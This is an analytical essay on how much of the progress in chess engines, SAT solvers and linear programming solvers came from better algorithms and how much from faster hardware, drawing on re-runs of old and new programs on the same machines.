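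In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the LessWrong contributor hippke ran about 10,000 games in which Stockfish 8, a 2016 engine without a neural network, played slower copies of itself and older engines. Slowed to the speed of a 100 MHz 486 processor from 1994, Stockfish 8 reached 2,850 points, the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov. IBM had needed a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997. Hippke estimated that better algorithms had reduced the computation needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, equivalent to slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

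*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) repeated the analysis with Stockfish's measured speed on old processors instead of general speed ratings. This moved the date at which a home computer running Stockfish could have matched Kasparov from 1994 to 1997. PC engines of the time reached that level only around 2006, so Stockfish would still have been about ten years ahead.

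The date could be too early or too late. By hippke's figures, a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 could search 6,200 positions a second, or about 140,000 per move at the pace of the test. Stockfish 8 had a rating of 2,977 when searching roughly that many positions per move, which would put it above Kasparov two years earlier. Hippke expects errors of "a factor of a few" for machines from before 2000. The comparison with Kasparov is even less certain, since his rating came from games against people and Stockfish's came from games against other engines. When a reader asked whether Elo had changed its meaning since the 1990s, hippke replied that top players had arguably just become stronger. That doesn't make the two ratings comparable, because ratings from separate groups of opponents have no common zero point.

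Readers also raised concerns about memory. In a comment on *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke acknowledged that the test had given Stockfish 1 GB, which was almost unheard of on a 486. Later measurements in *Useful data* suggest that memory matters less than one might expect. Stockfish 15.1 lost 48 Elo points in one-minute games when its hash table was cut from 64 MB to 1 MB, and 95 in four-minute games when it was cut from 256 MB to 1 MB. A slow computer fills its table more slowly, so it should lose less from having a small one.

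### An old engine on new computers

The other half of Christiano's design, running an old engine on new hardware, was harder to carry out. Versions of Fritz from before 2001 use an interface that modern testing software doesn't support, so *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) used Rebel 6, another strong engine of the 1990s. Rebel lost all 1,000 of its games against Stockfish on a modern computer. By the Elo formula, this suggests a gap of more than about 1,100 points, but it doesn't show how much extra time Rebel would need to match Stockfish.

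Hippke then compared Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021, in games of 30 seconds or less. The older version needed 32 times as much computation to play equally well. Good desktop processors for under $1,000 became about 8 times faster over the same period. With 8 times the computation, Stockfish 3 gained 189 points. The two versions were 379 points apart on the CCRL rating list and 631 apart in the Stockfish team's own tests. Hippke compared the 189-point gain with each of these gaps and concluded that computing power explained 30 to 50% of the progress and algorithms 50 to 70%.

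This calculation overstates hardware's share. Both gaps come from tests on equal hardware, so they measure only the software, while the full improvement from the old engine on the old computer to the new engine on the new one also includes the hardware gain. Adding the 189 points from hardware to the 379 from CCRL gives hardware a share of 33%, and adding them to 631 gives 23%. Measured in doublings of computation, hardware contributed three and software five, which gives hardware 38%. Algorithms therefore supplied roughly 60 to 75% of the progress between 2013 and 2021.

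The smaller gap is more believable because tests between versions of the same engine tend to exaggerate differences, as a commenter warned when hippke first guessed that the split would be 70% software. If 8 times the computation added 189 points, the remaining factor of 4 probably added fewer than 190, for a total below 379.

Stockfish's developers have since run something close to both of Christiano's matches, with versions only three years apart. *Useful data* compares Stockfish 14 (2021) with Stockfish 17 (2024). Stockfish 17 plays about as well in ten seconds as Stockfish 14 does in a minute, which is a factor of 6. When Stockfish 17 has a minute, Stockfish 14 needs about 16 minutes to match it. The second figure is an extrapolation, because the largest handicap in the published results is a factor of 8, and Stockfish 17 was still ahead at that handicap. On these figures, the improvement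 more than doubles when the games become six times longer. Computers were similar when the two versions were released, so better adaptation to new machines is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Search methods that save more work at greater depth would produce the same pattern.

### What a doubling of computation is worth

People on chess forums often say a doubling is worth about 70 Elo points. The measurements range from less than half that to several times as much. Each of the first four rows below is an average of hippke's results for Stockfish 8 over three doublings, because the individual results vary erratically. The other rows come from *Useful data*.

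| Engine | Increase in computation | Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 4,300 to 34,000 positions per move | 271 |
| Stockfish 8 | 34,000 to 273,000 | 105 |
| Stockfish 8 | 273,000 to 2.2 million | 70 |
| Stockfish 8 | 2.2 million to 17.5 million | 21 |
| An older Stockfish | 10 to 80 seconds per player | about 130 |
| An older Stockfish | 60 to 480 seconds | 73 |
| Stockfish 14 | 10 to 40 seconds | 62 |
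| Stockfish 14 | 60 to 240 seconds | 38 |

The gains clearly decline at higher speeds, but hippke's lowest figure is probably too low. One commenter was surprised by such small gains at a million positions per move. The developers measured gains more than three times as large in their test from 60 to 480 seconds, which covers about the same range as hippke's last row. Hippke played without an opening book, which makes draws more likely, and some of the matches had only 100 games, too few to measure a difference of 14 or 20 points.

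Frequent draws compress ratings at the top of the lists, and they also reduce the Elo gain from a doubling. Suppose 90% of games are drawn and the better engine wins all the rest. It scores 55%, a lead of only 35 Elo points. If 98% are drawn, it can lead by at most 7 points. In one-minute games from fairly balanced openings, Stockfish 17 won 13,475 pairs of games against Stockfish 14 and lost 131, but tied 22,234, so its lead was only 72 points. From openings that favour White, the lead was 164 points.

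In 2016 a contributor to the TalkChess thread *Doubling of time control* fitted a curve to results for the engine Komodo. The curve implied that doubling the thinking time would eventually give no advantage, once every game between equal copies of the engine ended in a draw. This limit applies to games from the normal starting position. Unbalanced openings postpone it, but extra time still becomes less valuable. In the tournament between Stockfish versions, 20% more time was worth about 40 points to Stockfish 11 and only 25 to Stockfish 15, because a stronger engine already finds most of the moves that a slightly longer search would reveal.

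Longer games don't always shrink the difference between two engines. Stockfish 9 was 58 points better than Stockfish 8 in ten-second games and 69 points better in one-minute games.

The handicap matches show how far off a conversion from Elo to efficiency can be. Stockfish 17's lead over Stockfish 14 from unbalanced openings was about 165 points in both ten-second and one-minute games. At the 99 points per doubling that Erdil and colleagues used, both leads convert to an efficiency gain of a factor of about 3.2, but the handicap matches gave factors of 6 and 16. For NNUE, by contrast, the Elo gain fell by more than a third with longer games while the computation saved stayed about the same. Computer Chess Index found a gain of 168 points in its fastest games and 105 in its one-minute games. At the older Stockfish's 130 and 73 points per doubling, these convert to efficiency gains of about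 2.4 and 2.7.

### Why a regression gives hardware most of the credit

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found a very different split between computing power and other factors. They collected records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and compared the Elo ratings of 31 programs with the computing power they used. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rating 242 points higher, or 73 points per doubling. Differences in computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings, leaving 12% for everything else, including algorithmic improvements independent of hardware.

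The 88% measures how closely the programs follow a line, not the share of progress that hardware caused. In the data, computing power grew by 38% a year and ratings rose by 37.6 points a year. Suppose that doubling computing power adds 40 points by itself. Hardware then accounts for about 19 points a year and algorithms for the other 19. But because both improve steadily, the programs still lie close to a straight line, and a regression on computing power alone would give 81 points per doubling and explain almost all of the variation.

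Thompson and colleagues defend the claim that computing power causes better play by citing experiments in which programs play better with more of it. Those experiments are convincing, but they don't settle how much of the historical rise came from hardware. Thompson and colleagues also state that the share they attribute to computing power includes the changes to algorithms that programmers needed to make use of it. In a match between old and new engines on a modern computer, those changes count as software improvements.

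They also measured computing power in chess differently, by the number of positions a program examines per second, which depends on the program as well as the computer. By this measure, Stockfish would have appeared to lose computing power when NNUE halved its speed. Finally, their data cover six decades, including the years when developers moved to supercomputers, while hippke's split covers eight years in which desktop processors became only 8 times faster. Hardware may well have mattered more in the earlier period, when programs were slow and each doubling of speed added more playing strength.

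### Steady gains and one large burst

The Stockfish tournament allows an estimate of efficiency growth that doesn't assume a fixed value for a doubling. Every version also played with 20% more time, so the gap between one version and the next can be expressed as a number of 20% increases. The results below are for five-second games with unbalanced openings.

| Versions | Released | Elo gain | Efficiency gain | Rate per year |
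|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 11 | January 2016 to January 2020 | 231 | 2.9-fold | 31% |
| 11 to 12 | January to September 2020 | 174 | 2.3-fold | 270% |
| 12 to 15 | September 2020 to April 2022 | 222 | 4.1-fold | 140% |

These estimates are rough and probably low, because each additional 20% of time helps slightly less than the one before. They show that progress sped up in 2020 and stayed fast well after the release that introduced NNUE. Developers spent the next two years finding better networks, and Stockfish 15 used the fourth generation of the design. From Stockfish 14 to 17, the sixfold gain in fast games works out to about 75% a year, which is below the peak rate but still more than twice the rate before NNUE.

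The 2025 and 2026 releases continue this record. Stockfish's own figures are the largest gains from its tests, while Pohl's come from games with 30 minutes per player.

| Release | Compared with | Stockfish's figure | Pohl's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (September 2024) | 16 | up to 46 | 35 |
| 17.1 (March 2025) | 17 | up to 20 | 11 |
| 18 (January 2026) | 17 | up to 46 | 29 |
| 19 (September 2026) | 18 | up to 44 | 30 |

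Stockfish 18 gave its network direct information about which pieces are under threat. Stockfish 19 added information about pairs of pawns and removed a second, smaller network that had played some positions poorly. Stockfish gained 59 points on Pohl's list in the two years from version 17 to version 19, about the same yearly rate as from version 16 to 17. The ratings have margins of error of 3 to 9 points, so differences between single releases aren't very informative.

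Thirty Elo points a year is a small gain next to the jump of 2020, but extra computation also adds far fewer points in these long games. If doubling the computation still adds 38 points, as it did for Stockfish 14 in much shorter games, efficiency is growing by about 70% a year. If doubling adds less, efficiency is growing faster. This conversion becomes unreliable as draws come to dominate, because a few Elo points can then correspond to an enormous amount of extra time.

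### New engines on slow machines

New engines keep an advantage on slow computers, but a smaller one. In hippke's 2020 test, the gap between Stockfish 8 and the older engines narrowed at the speed of a 386, a processor from the 1980s. Hippke thought this was because no algorithm can do much with so little computation. Another possible reason is that developers don't try to improve play at those speeds. Most of their tests use fast games on modern computers, where an engine can still search millions of positions per move. Hippke also ran Stockfish 8 without adapting it to old processors, and thought that adapting it might make it a few times faster.

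Engines that use neural networks lose more strength on slow hardware than engines without them. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) reached a rating of about 3,000 at the speed of a 200 MHz Pentium, while Stockfish 8 needed half as much computation to reach that level. NNUE is much smaller than Lc0's network, but it depends on instructions that perform many calculations at once, which processors of the early 1990s didn't have.

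One of Christiano's commenters raised a different problem with neural networks. Matches on equal hardware account for the computation used during play but not the computation used in training, which would have been unaffordable in the 1990s. The commenter thought the large gains came from hardware that made networks practical, since the basic algorithms were old. Christiano replied that research also improves network designs and training methods, and that these improvements should count as software progress too. But he had asked for tests to exclude knowledge that took large computers to produce, and he preferred a Stockfish version from before NNUE. Recent versions would be hard to fit into his design because the developers trained Stockfish 18's networks on more than 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated.

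## Old and new SAT solvers compared on equal hardware

A SAT solver has no opponent, so draws don't compress its results as they do for chess engines. A formula from 2002 is also as hard today as it was then. But the gains vary enormously between formulas, as they did in the competitions Grace studied.

### From backtracking to learned clauses

In the early 1990s, most solvers that could also prove a formula had no solution used a method called DPLL, after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who developed it around 1960. Suppose a long formula includes the clauses "not r or s", "not r or not t" and "not p or not s or t". A DPLL solver might go through these steps:

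1. It guesses that p is true. None of the three clauses forces another value yet.
2. It guesses that q, which appears only elsewhere in the formula, is true.
3. It guesses that r is true. Now "not r or s" requires s to be true, and "not r or not t" requires t to be false. Programmers call this step propagation.
4. With p and s true and t false, the clause "not p or not s or t" is false. The solver has reached a conflict.

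DPLL then changes its latest guess and tries r as false. It keeps no record of what caused the conflict, so if it later changes q to false, it may again guess that r is true and reach the same conflict. With 20 irrelevant guesses between p and r instead of one, it could reach this conflict about a million times.

A CDCL solver works out which guesses caused the conflict. Both s and t got their values from r, so the conflict depends only on p and r. The solver adds the clause "not p or not r" to the formula. It then jumps back to the point just after it guessed p, which also cancels the guess about q. There, the new clause forces r to be false. From then on, whenever p is true, the solver sets r to false without first trying r as true.

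### What solvers added to CDCL

João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced learning of this kind in their solver GRASP in 1996. GRASP chose each guess to satisfy as many clauses as possible, which took a lot of computation at every step.

Chaff, released in 2001, made both propagation and guessing much faster. A clause can force a value only when all but one of its entries are false, so Chaff watches two entries in each clause and checks the clause only when one of them becomes false. In a clause with 100 entries, changes to the other 98 require no work, and neither does undoing a guess. Chaff also gives each variable an activity score, which rises when the variable appears in a newly learned clause and fades with time. The solver guesses a value for the variable with the highest score, which concentrates the search on the part of the formula that has recently caused conflicts. The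 paper that introduced the solver, *Chaff*, attributes the gains to careful engineering.

In 2005 a program called SatELite began to simplify formulas before the search. If x appears only in "x or y" and "not x or z", SatELite replaces both clauses with "y or z", which removes x. It does this only when the number of clauses doesn't grow. In 2009 the solver PrecoSAT began to pause the search to simplify the formula further, since learned clauses can make new simplifications possible. Developers then had to decide when to pause and for how long, which is hard to get right.

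Learned clauses also slow propagation as they pile up, so a solver has to delete some of them. Glucose, another solver from 2009, scores each clause by the number of different guesses at which its variables got their values. In the example, p got its value at the first guess and r at the third, so "not p or not r" scores 2. Glucose keeps clauses with low scores because they are more likely to be useful again.

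Kissat won the competition in 2020 with a faster way of finding solutions. It sometimes switches to local search, which gives every variable a value and then changes one value at a time to reduce the number of false clauses. It also saves the largest set of values it has found without a conflict and reuses them in later guesses. Its predecessor CaDiCaL had used both ideas a year earlier. These additions supplement CDCL, which is still the core of the winning solvers.

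### New solvers on a 1999 computer

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared advances in hardware with advances in algorithms. They ran old solvers on a computer from 2019 with a 3 GHz Xeon processor, and new solvers on a computer from 1999 with a 467 MHz Pentium III.

Both teams worked on the same 200 instances, which came from competitions in 2009 and 2012. Older collections were too easy for modern solvers, and some newer instances were too large for the old computer. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory per instance. These are the numbers of instances solved:

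| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| GRASP (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| Siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSAT (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers on the old computer solved 94 instances on average, and the old solvers on the new computer solved 80. Both groups solved 124 if we count every instance that at least one solver in the group finished. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

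A tie means that the new solvers' better algorithms gave about the same speedup as the newer computer. The newer computer's clock speed is 6.4 times higher. Its processor also does more per cycle and has larger caches, so the full hardware speedup is greater than 6.4, and the speedup from algorithms on these instances must be at least about as large.

Improving the hardware and the solvers together also gained more than the sum of the separate gains. Old solvers on the old computer solved an average of 53 instances. Replacing only the computer added 27 and replacing only the solvers added 41, but replacing both added 138. The choice of instances may explain some of this, if many were just out of reach with a single improvement. But MapleSAT was also the best of the new solvers on the 2019 computer and the worst on the 1999 one, where even MiniSat, a solver from 2008, beat it by 84 instances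 to 77. Fichte and colleagues suspect that MapleSAT's developers had tuned it closely to modern hardware. Christiano worried about the same effect in chess, where some of the apparent progress is adaptation to bigger computers.

Fichte and colleagues also ran a set of solvers by Donald Knuth, who had programmed different methods in the same plain style without hardware tricks. On the 2019 computer, his DPLL solver finished 4 instances and his CDCL solver 98. Simplifying the formulas beforehand raised these counts to 45 and 104. On the 1999 computer, the CDCL solver finished only 31, fewer than the older DPLL method finished on the 2019 computer with simplification.

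The most serious objection is that nobody checked the answers. In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) call the experiment "bogus". They point out that zChaff reported a solution to an instance that has none, within 0.1 seconds and without making a single guess, and that GRASP made the same mistake. They found contradictory answers on nine instances for the old solvers and seven for the new ones, not counting instances that only zChaff reported solving. They think correcting the errors would make the new solvers look much better than they did in the published result. Quick wrong answers might also explain why GRASP solved only three more instances on a much faster computer. Biere and colleagues develop solvers or help run the competition, and they acknowledge that this gives them an interest in showing progress. But the errors made the old solvers look better, so they don't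 weaken the conclusion that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware.

### Timeouts that became seconds

The contest compares only two dates, so it doesn't show when the gains occurred between them. Marques-Silva collected two sets of timings that cover the early years in more detail, and Grace reproduces both. In the first set, the time to solve one instance fell from more than 3,000 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 1996, a speedup of at least 300,000 times. The time for another fell from 41 seconds to 1.2 seconds, a speedup of 34 times.

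The second set follows nine instances through five solvers. Five of them are enough to show the pattern (times in seconds):

| Instance | POSIT (1994) | GRASP (1996) | Chaff (2003) | MiniSat (2003) | PicoSAT (2008) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf1355-638 | 311 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| design_1 | over 1,800 | 35 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| 4pipe_4_ooo | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | 17 | 111 | 45 |
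| w08_15 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | 99 | 72 |
| c6288 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 |

Almost all the progress in this table came before 2004. PicoSAT was slower than MiniSat on four of the nine instances and faster on three, by a factor of at most 2.5. Neither could solve the other two.

Marques-Silva picked the instances to show how fast solvers had improved, so they are weak evidence of typical progress. Grace could not tell which hardware he had used. The 1994 time for one instance, bf1355-638, is also inconsistent, at 1,805 seconds in the first set and 311 in the second. But neither faster computers nor errors of this size can explain speedups of thousands of times within two years, so learning from conflicts did turn an impractically long search into a short one on some formulas.

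### Thirty years of winners on one machine

Biere and colleagues collected competition-winning solvers going back to 1992 and ran them on the same type of computer from 2016. Old solvers often failed on modern systems or gave wrong answers because of built-in limits on formula size, so the group repaired them. After the repairs, no two solvers gave contradictory answers. Each solver had 5,000 seconds and up to 127 GB of memory per instance.

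Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2024), in *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving*, extended the comparison to the 2023 winner and added more instances. The largest collection has 5,355 instances from the competition's anniversary track in 2022. The table gives the number solved by some of the main solvers:

| Solver | 2004 set (324) | 2022 set (400) | 2023 set (400) | Anniversary set (5,355) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
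| POSIT (1995) | 3 | 24 | 30 | 865 |
| GRASP (1997) | 5 | 7 | 15 | 795 |
| Chaff (2001) | – | 47 | 87 | 1,715 |
| SatELite with MiniSat (2005) | 165 | 148 | 110 | 2,598 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 210 | 190 | 141 | 3,027 |
| Lingeling (2014) | 239 | 205 | 176 | 3,470 |
| MapleSAT (2019) | 255 | 245 | 203 | 3,703 |
| Kissat (2020) | 264 | 276 | 220 | 3,886 |
| Kissat-MAB (2021) | 264 | 284 | 223 | 3,953 |
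| Kissat-MAB-HyWalk (2022) | 263 | 281 | 232 | 3,930 |
| SBVA-CaDiCaL (2023) | 261 | 272 | 285 | 3,906 |

The table differs from Marques-Silva's timings on the early burst. In those timings, GRASP was far ahead of POSIT, a DPLL solver. On the anniversary set, GRASP solved slightly fewer instances than POSIT, and Chaff solved twice as many as either. Clause learning was a breakthrough on some formulas in 1996, but it did not help widely until Chaff added faster propagation and better guesses.

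Biere and colleagues describe progress since then as mostly slow, with a jump every three to five years. They link one jump to simplification before the search, which arrived around 2005. In their results, better search seems to have contributed more. On the 2022 set, the 2003 winner solved 77 instances, the 2005 version of MiniSat solved 135 on its own, and MiniSat combined with the simplifier SatELite solved 148. On the 2023 set, adding SatELite did not change the total.

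The jump in 2020 also looks smaller when solvers other than the winners are included. On the 2022 set, Kissat solved 31 more instances than the 2019 winner, but CaDiCaL, the 2019 runner-up, also solved 21 more than that winner.

Newer solvers tend to do better even on instances from after their release, as Kissat did on the 2022 set. Tuning to published instances, already a concern with the competitions of 2007 to 2011, therefore can't explain all of this progress. Laurent Simon, one of the competition's founders, suggested that the way organisers now select instances might favour newer solvers. Biere and colleagues responded by comparing solvers on a set from 2011, and found much the same progress.

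The choice of instances can still matter a great deal, as it did in 2023. SBVA-CaDiCaL solved 53 more of the 2023 instances than the previous winner, but fewer than it on each of the other three sets. It shortens formulas by adding variables. Suppose a formula pairs each of a, b and c with each of d and e, in six clauses such as "a or d". With a new variable x, five clauses can replace them: "not x or a", "not x or b", "not x or c", "x or d" and "x or e". If x is true, then a, b and c must all be true, and if x is false, then d and e must be. The saving grows with the number of pairs. Competitors submit some of the instances themselves, and Biere and colleagues think many teams had submitted combinatorial puzzles that such techniques handle well. Even CaDiCaL from 2019 solved 256 of the 2023 instances, more than any winner from 2020 to 2022 did.

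### The competitions of 2024 to 2026

In 2024, Biere and colleagues previewed a new version of Kissat that solved 301 instances from the 2022 set and 290 from the 2023 set, more than any earlier winner on either. This is better evidence of general progress than the 2023 result, because the gain appears on both sets. The new version won all three main-track categories of the 2024 competition, according to the Chair of Computer Architecture's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*.

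*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the next winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 327 of 400 instances and that Kissat itself came second with 321. According to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), the 2026 winner solved only 276. That solver combined Kissat with Satsuma, a program that looks for symmetries. For example, if swapping two variables leaves a formula unchanged, a solver can skip half of the combinations that give them different values.

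The organisers changed both the instances and the computers, so the drop from 327 to 276 doesn't mean that solvers got worse. The 2025 competition used machines with 30 GB of memory instead of 128 GB, and some runs crashed because they ran out. SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* lists another type of computer for 2026, with a memory limit of 32 GB.

There are few same-machine results for these years. *The SAT Museum*'s comparison stops at the 2024 version of Kissat. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) ran the 2025 winner on the 2024 instances, but used it as a baseline for a solver that AI agents had improved. The recent competitions show that developers are still finding better combinations of methods, but they don't give a rate of improvement to compare with earlier years.

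### Why there is no single speedup factor

On the 2022 set, GRASP solved 7 instances and Kissat-MAB solved 284. GRASP ran out of time or memory on at least 277 of the instances Kissat-MAB solved. It might have needed 10 times the time limit or a billion times to solve them, so the two counts can't be used to calculate a speedup.

Speedups range from 34-fold to more than 300,000-fold in Marques-Silva's first set alone, even counting only instances where both times are known. Some old solvers are still the best choice for certain formulas. On the anniversary set, the 1992 competition winner, Boehm1, was the fastest solver on 149 instances, 5 of which no other solver in the comparison solved.

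The time limit also affects the comparison. After 2,500 seconds, the version of MapleSAT that won in 2016 changes how it chooses guesses, and on instances from 2002 it then quickly solves many more. It looks competitive with a limit of 5,000 seconds but would look much weaker with a limit of 2,000.

The competition's own scoring has a similar problem. Its PAR-2 score is the average running time, counting each unsolved instance as twice the time limit. In 2025 the limit was 5,000 seconds, so each unsolved instance counted as 10,000. The winner's score was 2,265, of which 1,825 came from its 73 unsolved instances. A different limit would have changed most of the score without any change to the program.

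The 2026 results give a rough idea of how much more computation it can take to solve a few more instances. The main-track winner solved 276 instances with up to 5,000 seconds on one core. The parallel-track winner solved 300 with 1,000 seconds on 32 cores, which is 6.4 times as much computation for 24 more instances. With 200 seconds on 800 cores, or 32 times the main-track computation, the same parallel solver reached 301. Parallel solvers duplicate some of their work, so a single faster core would probably do better than these figures suggest. But a gain of 20 instances can clearly correspond to a large gain in efficiency.

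### Progress after the early burst

Gains slowed after the early burst but have continued. On the anniversary set, the number of unsolved instances fell by about 6% a year between Chaff in 2001 and MiniSat in 2008, and by about 4% a year from then to Kissat-MAB in 2021. Chaff and MiniSat could solve many instances that needed only a competent CDCL solver, while Kissat had to make progress on those that earlier solvers had failed to solve.

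These percentages are for instances solved, and efficiency may have grown at a different rate. If each remaining instance is much harder than the last, a solver has to become many times faster to keep solving them at the same pace. A set with few unsolved instances left can also mislead, because it limits how much improvement later solvers can show. In the Time Leap Challenge, MiniSat from 2008 solved 178 of 200 instances on the new computer, compared with 93 for Siege, so the following decade could add at most 22 more. The 2004 set also leaves recent solvers little room to show improvement.

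Progress on newer instances looks more like a series of uneven jumps than a steady slowdown. On the 2022 set, the 2014 winner solved 15 more instances than the 2008 winner, and the 2020 winner solved 71 more than the 2014 winner. The new Kissat of 2024 solved another 25. However, newer sets may favor newer solvers.

PicoSAT's poor showing in Marques-Silva's table may also overstate the slowdown after 2003, because PicoSAT was not the strongest solver of its time. On the 2004 set, the 2007 version of PicoSAT solved 172 instances and the 2008 version of MiniSat solved 210. Marques-Silva in 2019 and Sakallah in 2023 still maintained that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough in nearly two decades. Biere and colleagues consider their own results a refutation. The two views are partly compatible, since solvers have improved a great deal without any change to the basic method as large as the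 move from DPLL to CDCL.

Recent solvers have improved much more on formulas that have a solution than on those that don't. On the anniversary set, Lingeling (2014) solved 1,538 formulas that have a solution, and Kissat-MAB (2021) solved 1,932. For formulas without a solution, the number solved rose only from 1,932 to 2,021. Local search can help find a solution but can't prove that none exists, and some formulas have no short proof of the kind that CDCL produces.

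The gains also depend on what people use a solver for. Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, cited by Biere and colleagues, studied MaxSAT, where a program repeatedly calls a SAT solver on related formulas to satisfy as many clauses as possible. The competition winners from 2016 to 2020 were no better at this than MiniSat, except on two families of instances. But CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a wide margin on another task with repeated calls, finding the variables that have the same value in every solution.

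## Old and new linear programming solvers compared on equal hardware

Old linear programming solvers usually finish given enough time, so re-running them can show how many times faster the new ones are. When an old SAT solver times out, the comparison gives only a lower bound on the speedup. Linear programming has several very different methods, and the fastest varies from problem to problem, so some of the recorded progress comes from having more methods to choose from.

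### Simplex and barrier methods

George Dantzig invented the simplex method in 1947. His version, now called primal simplex, is the one used in the earlier workshop example, where the best plan for four hours and six planks was three stools and one table. Primal simplex has a workable plan at every step and keeps improving it.

The dual simplex method starts with a plan that is too good to be possible and repairs it. It might start with six stools, which would earn 18 but take six hours. Making fewer stools would cost 3 in profit for each hour saved. Replacing three stools with one table costs only 2 per hour saved, so the method does that and reaches the same answer. The method is especially useful in mixed-integer programming, where a solver keeps adding constraints to problems it has already solved. The old answer then breaks only the new constraint, and the method can often repair that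 answer in a few steps.

Robert Bixby, who co-founded the companies behind CPLEX and Gurobi, has written much of the history of these methods. His *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012) says that Lemke proposed dual simplex in 1954, but that for decades solvers used it almost only for such repairs. AMPL's *The Evolution of Computationally Practical Linear Programming* describes dual simplex as a former curiosity that is now the preferred method.

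An airline model from the late 1980s helped to change its status. The model assigned aircraft to flights and had 4,420 constraints and 6,711 variables. The first version of CPLEX ran for seven hours on a Cray supercomputer without finding even a workable plan. Bixby (2022), in *Linear Programming A Historical View*, gives times for the same model with a later version, CPLEX 3.0, on one workstation:

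| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Primal simplex | 27,765 |
| Dual simplex, simple rule | 2,440 |
| Barrier | 1,400 |
| Dual simplex, steepest-edge rule | 273 |

The two dual versions differ only in how they choose the next repair. The simple rule picks the constraint that the plan violates most. The steepest-edge rule scales each violation by the length of the move that would repair it. It takes more work per step but usually needs far fewer steps, and here it made the solver nine times faster.

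Barrier methods, also called interior-point methods, go through the middle of the permitted region instead of around its edge. They became practical after Narendra Karmarkar published a fast method of this kind in 1984. AT&T's attempt to sell it largely failed, but other researchers connected it to older work and had a strong barrier code by about 1991. A barrier method adds a penalty that grows without limit as a plan approaches a constraint, then weakens the penalty step by step. With a logarithmic penalty, the best plan for the workshop is about 2.6 stools and 0.9 tables at weight 1, and about 2.97 stools and 0.98 tables at weight 0.1.

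Each step of a barrier method requires solving a large system of equations, but the number of steps is small. When Bixby and others solved an airline's crew-scheduling problem in 1989, the barrier code took between 9 and 33 steps on problems with up to 45,083 variables. A barrier method stops near a corner, so solvers usually follow it with a procedure called crossover, which uses simplex steps to reach the corner.

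Two other techniques help both simplex and barrier methods. Presolve simplifies the problem before the main method starts. If the workshop also had a rule against making more than five stools, presolve could drop that rule, because five stools can't be made in four hours. Sparse linear algebra skips the zeros in the table of constraints. In the airline model, only 0.3% of the nearly 30 million entries are nonzero.

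### Bixby's re-runs of CPLEX

In the mid-1980s, many people thought that LP software had matured and that only faster machines would improve it. Bixby sought funding for research on LP computation in 1987 and 1988 and had "zero success". He released CPLEX in 1988 and later ran its old and new versions on the same machines.

Bixby found that LP algorithms became about 3,300 times faster between 1988 and 2004, while computers became about 1,600 times faster. The combined speedup is a factor of 5.3 million. Gurobi's *mathematical optimization past present and future (part 2)* wrongly attributes the whole five-million-fold speedup to algorithms.

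The 3,300-fold gain in efficiency is the speedup from the primal simplex method of 1988 to the best of three later methods: primal simplex, dual simplex and barrier. Bixby ran all three on every model in his test set and used the fastest time, including crossover for the barrier method. He acknowledges that this choice is debatable. Someone who doesn't know which method will be fastest has to run all three side by side, which takes up to three times the computation. If that extra computation is counted, the gain could be as low as 1,100-fold, which is less than the gain from hardware.

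Most of this improvement seems to have come before 1997. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) cite an earlier result of Bixby's that solvers became only 2.3 times faster on average between 1997 and 2001, across 677 models. At that pace, 1997 to 2004 would contribute a factor of about 4, leaving a factor of about 800 for the nine years before. Models with more than 500,000 constraints are an exception, as solvers became over 20 times faster on them between 1997 and 2001.

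Bixby (2009), in *Real Time Applications*, reports that the linear problems in a next-day planning system took over 40 hours with the primal simplex method of 1988 and 18 minutes with the dual simplex method of 1994. Ten years later, dual simplex still took 12 minutes.

Research effort was also rising during this apparent burst of progress. Karmarkar's paper revived interest in LP, and Bixby partly credits it for improvements in both simplex and barrier methods. The burst also drew on old ideas, since dual simplex was more than 30 years old when it became a general-purpose method.

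Progress in LP almost stopped after 2004. In 2012 Bixby wrote that there had been "essentially no improvements" in the standard algorithms since 2004, and he repeated the point in talks in 2015 and 2017. In 2022 he wrote that the pause had ended around 2015. Over the next seven years, simplex methods became about three times faster on large models.

### The 82-year calculation

The best-known figure for LP progress comes from a single model. In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) cited the mathematician Martin Grötschel's example of a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about one minute in 2003. PCAST attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and 43,000 to better algorithms, and said that in many areas the gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from hardware.

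The figures match an experiment that Bixby describes in several talks, using a model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. In November 2002 he started the 1988 version of CPLEX on a 2 GHz Pentium 4, and it finished after 29.8 days. On the same computer, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds.

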